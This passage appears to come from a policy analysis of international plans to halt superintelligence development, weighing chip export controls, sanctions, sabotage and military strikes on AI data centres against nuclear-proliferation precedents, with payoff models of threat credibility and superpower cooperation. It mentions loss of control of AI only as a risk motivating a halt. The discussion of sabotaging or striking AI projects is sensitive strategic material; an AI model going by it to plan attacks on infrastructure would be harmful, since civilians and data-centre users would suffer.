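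Halt plans need chip export controls that nobody can bargain away. If China stayed out of a halt and coalition factories ran short of magnets, some members would want to sell China chips in return for rare earths, which would be a normal trade deal. To prepare, the coalition would have to stockpile minerals and build refineries elsewhere, which takes years. China is also preparing. In April 2026 it gave officials the power to investigate foreign companies that move supply chains out of China, and to seize the assets of violators. A company that cut off Chinese customers at its own government's request could be punished for it.

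Export restrictions also cost supplying countries money, even without retaliation. China used to provide at least a fifth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. The company took a $5.5 billion charge when the US imposed the licence requirement in April 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026), and its chief executive lobbied for months to have the rules relaxed.

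### A partial cutoff and a complete one

The controls have made AI development in China slower and more expensive than it would have been. Chinese companies have had to use weaker chips, rent computing power abroad or buy from smugglers. But the controls have not stopped China from training models that come within months of the best American ones.

Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling. If perfect enforcement removed both, about 60% would be left. If that remainder grew at the worldwide rate of about 2.5 times a year, China would reach the original level roughly six or seven months late. The delay would be longer if Chinese factories could not increase output that quickly, and shorter if they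 replaced some of the lost supply.

The United States never tried to cut off China's chip supply completely. It allowed about a million chips to go to China legally in 2024 and approved most of another million in the first half of 2026. The record is therefore better evidence of whether a government will sustain a ban than of what a strict ban would achieve. American officials were trying to stay ahead of China, protect NVIDIA's sales, get a trade deal and discourage Huawei all at once. A government that accepted a halt because it feared human extinction would have fewer reasons to make exceptions, but one that accepted it reluctantly might make just as many.

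If every supplier joined a cutoff, Malaysia and Singapore would be members with a duty to track chips, so inspectors would investigate a $3.2 billion mismatch in trade statistics. Nobody could legally rent out a large cluster for a forbidden training run. South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would withhold memory chips, chipmaking machines and repairs. The commercial argument for exceptions would also be weaker, because a seller who refused an order would not lose it to a foreign competitor.

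None of this quite describes a cutoff of China, which itself supplies chips and the refined metals that other suppliers need. But if China joined the halt, a holdout such as Russia or North Korea would depend on the chips it already had and any it could smuggle.

Smuggling would still matter because halt plans try to control such small amounts of computing power. If a coalition stopped 99% of a flow as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for China, about 6,600 H100-equivalents would still get through. In one cluster, they could finish a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days, but a run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would take them almost five years.

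## Escalation risk of sanctions, sabotage and strikes

If a holdout smuggled in enough chips for a dangerous training run, a halt coalition would have to decide whether to go beyond export controls to sanctions, sabotage or force. No government is publicly known to have used sabotage or force to stop a foreign ASI project. The best evidence comes from attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes, which the halt plans also cite.

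Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the occasions when states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and describes such attacks as relatively rare. Governments tend to bomb the programmes they think they can damage with tolerable consequences. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. The record therefore probably makes strikes look safer than they would be against a strong opponent.

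### Sanctions on North Korea and Iran

Sanctions on North Korea came too late to prevent a bomb. The country announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the UN Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, a few days after the first North Korean nuclear test. North Korea tested five more devices by 2017, while the Council banned its exports of coal, textiles and seafood and limited its oil imports. The sanctions probably made the weapons more expensive, but any delay is hard to see. In 2022 a North Korean law declared the country's nuclear status irreversible.

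North Korea said in 1994 that it would treat sanctions as an act of war, but it did not go to war when they were imposed. Its hackers stole money abroad instead, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and, according to the FBI, about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. An AI holdout with equally good hackers could steal the models that a coalition refused to share with it.

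Enforcement of the sanctions on North Korea weakened over time. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. A coalition enforcing an AI halt would have the same problem with any great power that found a holdout useful.

Sanctions worked better on Iran, though slowly. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. By 2013 it had about 19,000. The pressure increased sharply in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, and its currency lost more than half its value.

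In 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. The US government estimated that Iran would then need a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

Russia and China had voted for the UN sanctions, so Iran could not easily turn to them for help. The United States also made an important concession when it agreed to let Iran keep a small enrichment programme, after years of insisting on none. The AI equivalent would be letting a holdout keep its ordinary AI industry under inspection, which MIRI's draft would allow.

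The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. In 2019 the US government blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers and on Saudi oil facilities, including one attack that briefly halved Saudi output. Iran denied responsibility. If the American account is right, the sanctions led to violence against targets that were easier to hit than the United States.

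In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and about four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Its leaders preferred a war they would probably lose to waiting for their fuel to run out. Karl Mueller mentions this decision in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. A complete chip embargo could put a holdout in Japan's position, because its stock of working chips would shrink every year, giving it a reason to act while it still could.

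### Sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Iran also faced sabotage as sanctions on it tightened. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant before security researchers discovered it in 2010, and Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. David Sanger, in *Confront and Conceal* (2012), reported that Obama administration officials thought American and Israeli sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found the evidence for serious damage inconclusive and argued that the attack might even have benefited Iran in the long run. Iran's production of enriched uranium continued to grow.

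Iran's possible retaliation for Stuxnet stayed below the level of war. In 2012 hackers erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with disrupting the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013. This supports the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can sabotage each other's projects without starting a war. But Aramco had nothing to do with Stuxnet, so retaliation for sabotaging an AI project might hit companies in countries that took no part in the sabotage.

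Later sabotage seems to have hardened Iran's position. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and restricted inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, higher than ever before and close to the 90% typical of weapons. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. It may also have wanted leverage in its indirect talks with the United States, which had begun before the explosion.

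### Strikes on Iraq and Syria

Scholars have argued most about the strike that Yudkowsky cites, Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq did not strike back because it was already fighting a war with Iran. France did not rebuild the destroyed reactor, and Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, reaches a more mixed verdict. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced the country onto a slower, more difficult technical route. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed stopped the programme.

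Whether Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would otherwise have done. The reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for weapons, and Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had misused the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981 makes it more likely that the attack was counterproductive. But Saddam Hussein might have started one later even without the attack. In that case, the attack would have delayed a bomb by several years by pushing Iraq onto a slower route.

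Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no good public evidence that it tried to build another. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, so the Syrian government could deny that it had lost anything important and was under little pressure to respond. This is an argument against requiring a public statement after a strike, as MIRI's Article XII would, although the draft allows a delay for security reasons.

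The United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets in Iraq over four nights in December 1998, after Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors. American officials estimated that the attacks set Iraq's missile programme back by at least a year. Iraq retaliated by refusing to let the inspectors return for almost four years. Investigators established after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. If inspectors had been in Iraq between 1998 and 2002, Western governments would have had better evidence of this before they went to war. A strike on a suspected AI project could likewise end the inspections that might have shown there was no project.

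### Iran since June 2025

The attacks on Iran are the largest test of whether bombing can stop a weapons programme. Israel began a 12-day air campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It also attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

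Officials disagreed at once about the damage. Fortune (2025) reported that an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while President Trump said the sites were "totally destroyed". Later estimates also conflict. In the Reuters article *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran would have needed nine months to build a weapon before the attacks and a year afterwards. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which is based on that article, gives the earlier figure as three to six months.

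These estimates depend on what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that before the strikes, US analysts thought Iran would need one or two weeks to enrich enough uranium and at least three months to assemble a bomb it could deliver. Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days.

The estimates of nine months and a year measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, so the attacks delayed it by more than the three-month difference. If Iran had decided in June 2025, it would have had a bomb by March 2026. In May 2026 it was still about a year away, so on these figures the attacks delayed it by at least 14 months. But US intelligence did not think Iran was actively building a weapon in 2025. If that was right, the attacks delayed a bomb that Iran might not have built.

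The attacks also ended most inspections. According to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, using information from June 2025, and has been unable to verify it since. Iran told the agency it could not discuss resuming monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks.

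Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

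The ceasefire lasted about eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They hit some nuclear sites, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports, but concentrated on Iran's conventional forces. Iran responded much more widely than in 2025, striking several neighbouring countries and closing the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil exports. It also hit Dimona, an Israeli town with a nuclear facility. Iranian state television called the Dimona strike retaliation for an attack on Natanz, according to The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

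Iran's foreign minister said in Republic World's *Risk of Renewed Conflict* that fighting resumed 15 days after a ceasefire agreement in June. By November the US Navy was blockading Iran, and talks had stalled over Iran's enriched uranium. Arutz Sheva's *יו"ר הפרלמנט האיראני* reported that Trump said he was inclined to begin another large campaign in 2027 if there was no agreement.

The Iranian government now seems less willing to compromise than it was in 2015. It gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium under that year's deal, but has now refused to send its stock abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Members of parliament are debating whether to change the country's nuclear doctrine and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Iran has not left yet, but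 the head of the parliament's security committee says parliament could pass a law to leave very quickly if the leadership decided to (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*).

This largely fits *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the historical record, which concludes that air strikes may halt a programme temporarily but can drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Supporters of the strikes can answer that Iran still has no known nuclear weapon. The second war also had causes other than the first strikes. But the attackers have not been able to stop after one campaign, and Scher and colleagues think an AI halt might have to last for decades. A coalition that relied on strikes would have to be ready to repeat them, and Iran's response in 2026 suggests that retaliation could grow.

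### What carries over to AI

Attacks on nuclear programs caused the longest delays where the target could not replace what it had lost. Iraq and Syria had built their reactors with foreign help, whereas Iran made its own centrifuges and could replace those that Stuxnet damaged. Most AI holdouts would be more like Iraq and Syria, because they would import their chips. A small state that lost 10,000 chips in a strike might never replace them if the export ban held. China, which makes chips, would be more like Iran.

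This is a good reason to expect strikes to delay an AI project longer than a nuclear one, but only if the coalition already controls the chip supply. Otherwise, the holdout could order more chips.

Bombing chips would not destroy a finished model, because its owner could keep copies in several countries. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Iran's enriched uranium may also have survived bombing, since the IAEA believes that much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but uranium cannot be copied as a model can. Losing its chips would still prevent a holdout from running many copies of its model or training a better one, but an attack would achieve much more if it came before training finished.

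Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it went into operation, and had years to plan the attack. A coalition enforcing an AI halt might have only days or months, and it would know less about its target. Before the 2025 war, inspectors could measure Iran's uranium stock to within a fraction of a kilogram, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a project is to ASI.

The difference would be smaller if the coalition adopted the early red line that Abecassis recommends and acted against the construction of large data centres, although most of them would be harmless.

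### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the attacks caused structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates cloud region went offline.

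Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain caused outages that affected banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software, Kahn reports (*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon said about 60 services had problems (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*).

An Iranian news agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and concerned such centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude, but nobody outside the company and the military knows whether the attacks interrupted that work. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region, according to the article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

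Kahn describes this as apparently the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a war, but there was probably an earlier one. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reported that Russia fired a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its 2022 invasion. Ukraine had changed its rules shortly before the invasion to allow government data in commercial clouds, and it then copied much of the data to data centres elsewhere in Europe. A government that expected a strike on its AI project could also copy its models abroad, though it could not move its chips as easily.

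Neither Russia nor Iran was trying to stop an AI project, so these attacks are weak evidence of how long a strike would delay one. They do show that data centres are vulnerable. Cooling units, generators and turbines stand outside, so an attacker can shut down a site without hitting the computers. Iran used relatively cheap weapons against some of the most expensive civilian buildings in the Middle East. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has suggested that data centres there might need missile defences.

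A coalition would have to expect similar retaliation. If it bombed a holdout's data centre, its own members' data centres would be obvious targets, particularly those that American companies have built close to hostile states. Iran has no nuclear weapons and a small AI industry, but it could still disrupt American cloud services abroad. Unlike states in an AI race, coalition members would not risk losing a lead, because they would already have given up frontier training. But losing a data centre would still hurt their economies, and the voters and companies that depended on its services might turn against the halt.

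Civilian use would also make it harder to justify the first strike. Unlike the Osirak reactor, a commercial data centre may serve hospitals and banks while part of it trains a banned model, and the laws of war require an attacker to weigh the harm to those users. A holdout could deliberately mix the two kinds of work for protection. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centres far from cities, but Mueller notes that a government can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. A holdout that feared a strike would have good reason to do so.

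### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible if the target believes the other side would carry it out. Its credibility depends on what the attacker would lose by attacking and what the attack would prevent. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how.

Let s be the chance that an attack stops the project and p the chance, in the attacker's opinion, that the project would otherwise cause a disaster. Let L be the loss from that disaster and C the cost of the target's retaliation. The attack prevents an average loss of s·p·L, so the government should carry out its threat if

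s·p·L > C

Suppose an attack would halve the chance of disaster (s = 0.5), a disaster would cause a loss of 100 (L = 100), and the attack itself would cause a loss of 8 (C = 8). A government that puts the chance of disaster at 30% expects an attack to prevent a loss of 15, which is more than 8, so it attacks. If it puts the chance at 10%, it expects to prevent a loss of only 5 and does not attack. It attacks only if it puts the chance above 16%.

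The nuclear cases roughly follow this pattern. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site but negotiated instead. American commanders expected a war on the peninsula to cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties in its first three months. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, its intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon, so the danger seemed less immediate than in North Korea. But Israel had already weakened Iran's air defences and its allies, so the expected harm from retaliation was also much lower.

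A government that is willing to attack still may not deter anyone. Let V be the target's gain if it completes the project and K the damage it suffers if the attack succeeds, and suppose that stopping is worth nothing to it. Even if the target is sure that an attack will come, it does better to continue as long as

(1 − s)·V > s·K

With V = 50, K = 10 and s = 0.5, continuing has an expected gain of 25 and an expected loss of 5, so the target continues. It stops only if s is above 0.83. If the target doubts that the attack will come, s must be higher still. For example, if an attack has a 90% chance of success, the target stops only if it thinks the attack is at least 93% likely.

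At p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, both sides do badly. The target carries on regardless, and the coalition attacks and suffers retaliation for only an even chance of stopping the project. Rehman and colleagues made this objection to MAIM, arguing that a state with little to lose might as well try.

The coalition could threaten greater damage, but with s = 0.5 the damage K would have to exceed 50, five times the original. Attacks on that scale would damage far more than the AI project and provoke harsher retaliation. If C rose above 15, a government that put the chance of disaster at 30% would no longer want to carry out the threat, and the target might realise this.

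Sanctions and rewards change the target's calculation more easily. Suppose sanctions reduce the target's payoff by 20 if it continues. It then stops if s, the chance that an attack succeeds, is above 0.5. An offer worth 20 for stopping has the same effect. With both, the target stops if s is above about 0.17, so even the threat of an attack that would probably fail can be enough. Iran accepted the 2015 nuclear deal under a similar combination of economic pressure, a background threat of force and an offer of relief.

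Mueller also points out that rewards have their own credibility problem. The United States abandoned the 2015 deal after three years, and Iran's foreign minister now asks why his country should sign another agreement if war might resume two months later. A holdout from an AI halt would ask the same question about any promise of chips or security.

An attack on a superpower would be less likely to succeed because there are more sites, and the retaliation could be nuclear. With s = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 40, a government would not attack even if it were certain of disaster. If it counted extinction as a loss of L = 1,000, it would attack once it put the chance above 20%. This is roughly Yudkowsky's position, but a rival government that does not share his estimate of the danger may find it hard to believe that anyone would act on it.

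Whether leaders would attack also depends on what kind of disaster they fear. James Fearon, in the same RAND collection as Mueller, argues that even very advanced AI would not let its owner safely disarm or invade a nuclear-armed state. That state could hide and move its weapons, use decoys or find other ways to deliver them, and nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. If he is right, the United States and China would lose less from a rival's lead than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and would have less reason to attack. Their loss from an AI that nobody can control would be just as large.

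Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of its AI, because a frightened rival may attack. Supporters of a halt have to be careful too when they warn governments about the danger of AI, because the fear that could bring a government to negotiate would also make it readier to attack a holdout.

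A major war would be the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how destructive it would be. Mueller is more concerned about small, deniable attacks. They look low-risk, and a threat of retaliation does not deter a state that expects to stay anonymous. They are also likely to cause only short delays in AI development, and they can grow into larger conflicts.

### Three kinds of target

The table applies this evidence to three kinds of holdout. The last column is the least certain because none of the cases involved a superpower. China's restrictions on rare earths in response to chip controls do give some idea of how a superpower would respond to sanctions. A small state protected by a superpower would be nearly as dangerous to attack as the superpower itself.

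| Measure | Small state | Middle power | Nuclear-armed superpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Strong pressure if its main trading partners take part, little if one of them refuses. Theft and hacking are the likeliest responses. | Can lead to a deal within several years, especially with an offer of relief. It may disrupt shipping or trade. | Expensive for both sides. It would restrict its own exports and look for partners outside the coalition. A desperate government might go to war. |
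| Sabotage | Months of delay, or longer if it cannot replace its chips. Open war is unlikely. | Months of delay. It would probably hide its project better, pursue it harder and attack easier targets in return. | Short delay, because work can move to other sites. It could respond in kind, and either side might mistake an attack for the start of a war. |
| Strikes | Could end the project if the chips are in a few known places and the export ban holds. Nearby data centres would be at risk. | A year or more of delay, but inspections would probably end, and the coalition might have to attack again. | Unlikely to stop the project, with a risk of nuclear war. The threat is hard to believe unless the attacker expects extinction. |

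## Whether the plans hold without the United States or China

No coalition could bomb the United States or China into halting AI development without suffering losses it would find unacceptable, unless it expected extinction otherwise. A halt plan therefore needs both countries' consent or a way to work without it. There are four cases: both join and a third state stays out, only China stays out, only the United States stays out, or neither joins, as is the case at the end of 2026.

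### How much time a partial halt buys

The November 2025 estimates by Scher and colleagues, mentioned at the start, were about six months for an American pause and perhaps a couple of years for a joint pause without wider enforcement.

The first estimate is consistent with the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models. But Epoch AI compared released models, and American companies may have better ones they have not released.

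The two countries' shares of the world's AI computing power suggest a much longer lead. On the Epoch AI figures given earlier, five American companies owned over 70% of it at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies roughly 7%, counting smuggled chips at the median estimate. The American companies therefore had about ten times as much. If a developer had to make up for a tenfold shortage through better algorithms alone, at the historical rate of a threefold improvement each year, it would need about 25 months:

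t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

By the same formula, a seven-month gap corresponds to only about a twofold shortage of computing power. Chinese companies do better than China's share of computing power suggests because they also rent chips abroad, and because a developer needs only enough chips for one large training run. A country's share better predicts how many copies of a model it could run than how soon it could train one.

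MIRI's estimate of a couple of years for the next developer is harder to check, because no country outside the United States and China has a company at the frontier. The estimate fits a developer with a tenth of the leaders' training capacity. For a developer with a hundredth, the formula gives about four years, though that developer would catch up sooner if it could keep buying chips.

Both estimates measure the time until somebody else reaches the point where the leaders stopped, not the time until ASI.

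### Both join and a third state stays out

MIRI wrote its draft for the case in which both the United States and China take part, which would give a coalition the most leverage. American and Chinese companies own at least three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and no major chip supplier could easily defy both governments. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the two countries into the agreement. They propose offering reluctant states access to AI infrastructure and security, which could matter to a small country with a dangerous neighbour.

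The United States and China would do most of the enforcing, which would work well against an isolated holdout but badly against a country that either of them protects. If Israel or Pakistan stayed out, for example, its protector could veto any action by the Executive Council that MIRI proposes, and the other superpower would have to decide whether to act alone.

Russia would be the hardest third state to deal with. It has little AI hardware, so an export ban would hurt it, but the threat of a strike on a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe.

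MIRI also warns that a holdout could break up the coalition without finishing its project. If members with their own chips doubted that anyone could stop the project, they might abandon the halt and join the race. Their joining could be more dangerous than the original project, since they would own most of the world's chips. Members would therefore have to be confident in their enforcement, even against a state that was probably too weak to build ASI.

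Commercial pressure could lead more states to stay out. MIRI expects firms outside the coalition to lobby their governments against joining, because they would keep the profits from getting close to ASI but would not have to cover the losses from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Some of the chips American companies own are in data centres abroad, where a host government that stayed out of the halt could seize them. The coalition would have to move or disable those chips before the halt began, while it was still trying to persuade the host to join.

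The middle powers' agreement would have achieved its main aim in this case, and its trade restrictions would apply to the remaining holdout. Aguirre's plan would work for as long as export controls and locks on chips were enough. Miotti's 2023 treaty would be much weaker, because its members could keep selling chips to the holdout, and MIRI's estimate of a couple of years would apply. Under the Sanders bill, the holdout would lose American chips if it had no comparable laws, but American companies could keep training in their existing data centres.

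### China stays out

If China stayed out, the United States and its allies would still control the best chip designs, lithography machines and memory. Taiwan could also join more easily, since Beijing would not be in the negotiations to object.

China has been turning down many finished chips, so withholding them would achieve less, and the coalition would have to rely on withholding memory and chipmaking equipment. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for NVIDIA's H200, though he thought China was probably many years behind with its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

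If the United States halted AI development completely, it would use up its seven-month lead over China. By the earlier export-control calculation, also cutting China off from smuggled and rented chips might add six or seven months, so China would catch up after a little over a year. The United States would then have to resume development, accept a Chinese lead or consider an attack.

As written, MIRI's draft could not operate without China, which is one of the two founding members of its council. Aguirre's plan would let the United States resume development if China did not take part, which would end the halt. The United States would have to notice a Chinese project quickly, because it would lose most of its lead if it waited six months to restart.

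The Sanders bill would stay in force whatever China did. Because the bill doesn't limit training, the United States would lose its lead more slowly than under a full pause, but the bill would also do less to prevent ASI.

If the United States joined the middle powers' agreement, that would remove the biggest obstacle to it, because the other members would no longer have to defy the country that protects them. But they would then be putting pressure on China, which depends on them less than the United States does. The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* would also still apply, because the United States could threaten to sabotage a Chinese project, though China has nuclear weapons and might retaliate.

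### The United States stays out

By MIRI's reasoning, a pause by China alone would gain no time, because the United States is in the lead and would carry on. China could still slow the United States by restricting supplies and weakening the American argument for racing.

China could withhold refined rare earths and gallium from the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold chipmaking machines, chemicals and memory. Like the embargo described earlier, this would slow American companies without stopping them, because they would keep the chips they own.

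If inspectors confirmed that China had stopped, American politicians would also lose an argument for continuing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium was impossible without losing the advantage over China, and Bessent said it was important to stay ahead, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Politicians could probably still cite the profits of AI companies or military advantage, but opponents of the race would have a much easier case to make.

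Enforcement would be weak without the United States. China is the only likely member that could threaten American data centres. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to join China in an embargo against the country that protects them, which is hard to imagine unless they were very frightened.

Only the middle powers' agreement sets out how to pressure the United States to halt. If the United States refused to take part, Aguirre's plan would never start, because it begins with an American pause, and the Sanders bill would not become law. MIRI's council would lack a founding member, and Miotti's treaty would bind every country except the one most likely to build ASI.

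### Both stay out

If neither the United States nor China joined a halt, Miotti's treaty could still formally take effect, but only the middle powers' agreement and *Superintelligence Strategy* offer a way to restrain the two superpowers. The agreement could pass its 20% thresholds without either country, but its members would have only a few years to use their embargo to persuade one of them to join.

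The embargo and sabotage proposals could reinforce each other. An embargo would make chips harder to replace, so sabotage would cause a longer delay. A government that could lose its best data centre for years might prefer to negotiate. But that government might also hide and protect its data centres, which would make sabotage harder and detection less reliable.

The table compares the plans as written. For the two plans that don't need a treaty between the superpowers, "join" means that a government halts its own frontier development.

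| Plan | Both join, a third state stays out | China stays out | The United States stays out | Both stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Works as intended, least reliably against a nuclear-armed state | Fails once China catches up | Fails | Fails |
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Binds members but does not stop the holdout | Does not restrain China | Does not restrain the United States | In force on paper at most |
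| *Keep the Future Human* | Works while chip controls are enough | The United States resumes | Never starts | Never starts |
| Middle powers' agreement | Works, with the superpowers' help | Delays China, which depends on members less | Delays the United States, if members resist its pressure | Designed for this, but can only delay unless a superpower joins |
| Sanders bill | Halts construction and denies the holdout American chips, but training continues | Same limits, with no way to stop China | Not law | Not law |
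| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Adds little to joint enforcement | American threat is stronger | Chinese threat is weaker | Designed for this, but may only slow the race |

A halt that lasts needs both superpowers, so much depends on whether they could come to want one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China could cooperate. Advocates of a US crash programme to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), like the Manhattan Project, assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make a race so dangerous that winning it would not be worth the risk.

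The immediate danger is war. If ASI could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished. China might not attack a US project if it had not noticed the importance of ASI, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide its project, but data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

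A country that avoided war might still lose control of its AI system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they think a decisive advantage would require a very sudden jump in AI ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a jump would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control would be most dangerous if the system could defeat every army.

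Even a controlled ASI could be used against its owner's country. The few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of the government, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather halt if the other halts but would rather race if the other races. The table gives one state's payoffs in their example. (Their printed version fits their description only if the other state's payoff comes first in each cell.)

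| | The other state halts | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a government thinks the other will halt with probability q. On average, halting is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so halting is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty. They also doubt that a treaty would need air strikes of the kind Yudkowsky proposed, since the prospect of a race and a war might be enough to enforce it.

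Another example in their paper is much less encouraging. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. With these numbers, it would halt only if it were more than 90% sure that China would halt too. If the danger of war and of a coup at home raised the risk from building to 50%, it would need to be only a little more than 50% sure.

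The two-state game from the introduction gives a similar rule. With a lead worth 10 and a catastrophe that costs 100, a government should halt if

p × q > 10%

where p is its estimate of the risk and q is its confidence that the other side will halt. At a risk of 30%, it needs to be more than one-third sure of its rival. At 12%, it needs to be more than 83% sure, and at 2% no amount of trust is enough. Inspections can raise q, but they do nothing for a government that thinks the risk is small.

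The argument also depends on governments caring more about survival than dominance. If racing alone were worth 12 in the table above instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other state did. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments put survival first. This is reasonable for their purpose, because the American advocates of a race say they want ASI for defence, but it may not be true of every government.

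### Whether inspectors could tell the difference

Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms control treaties are rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they weaken its defences. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this is easiest when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

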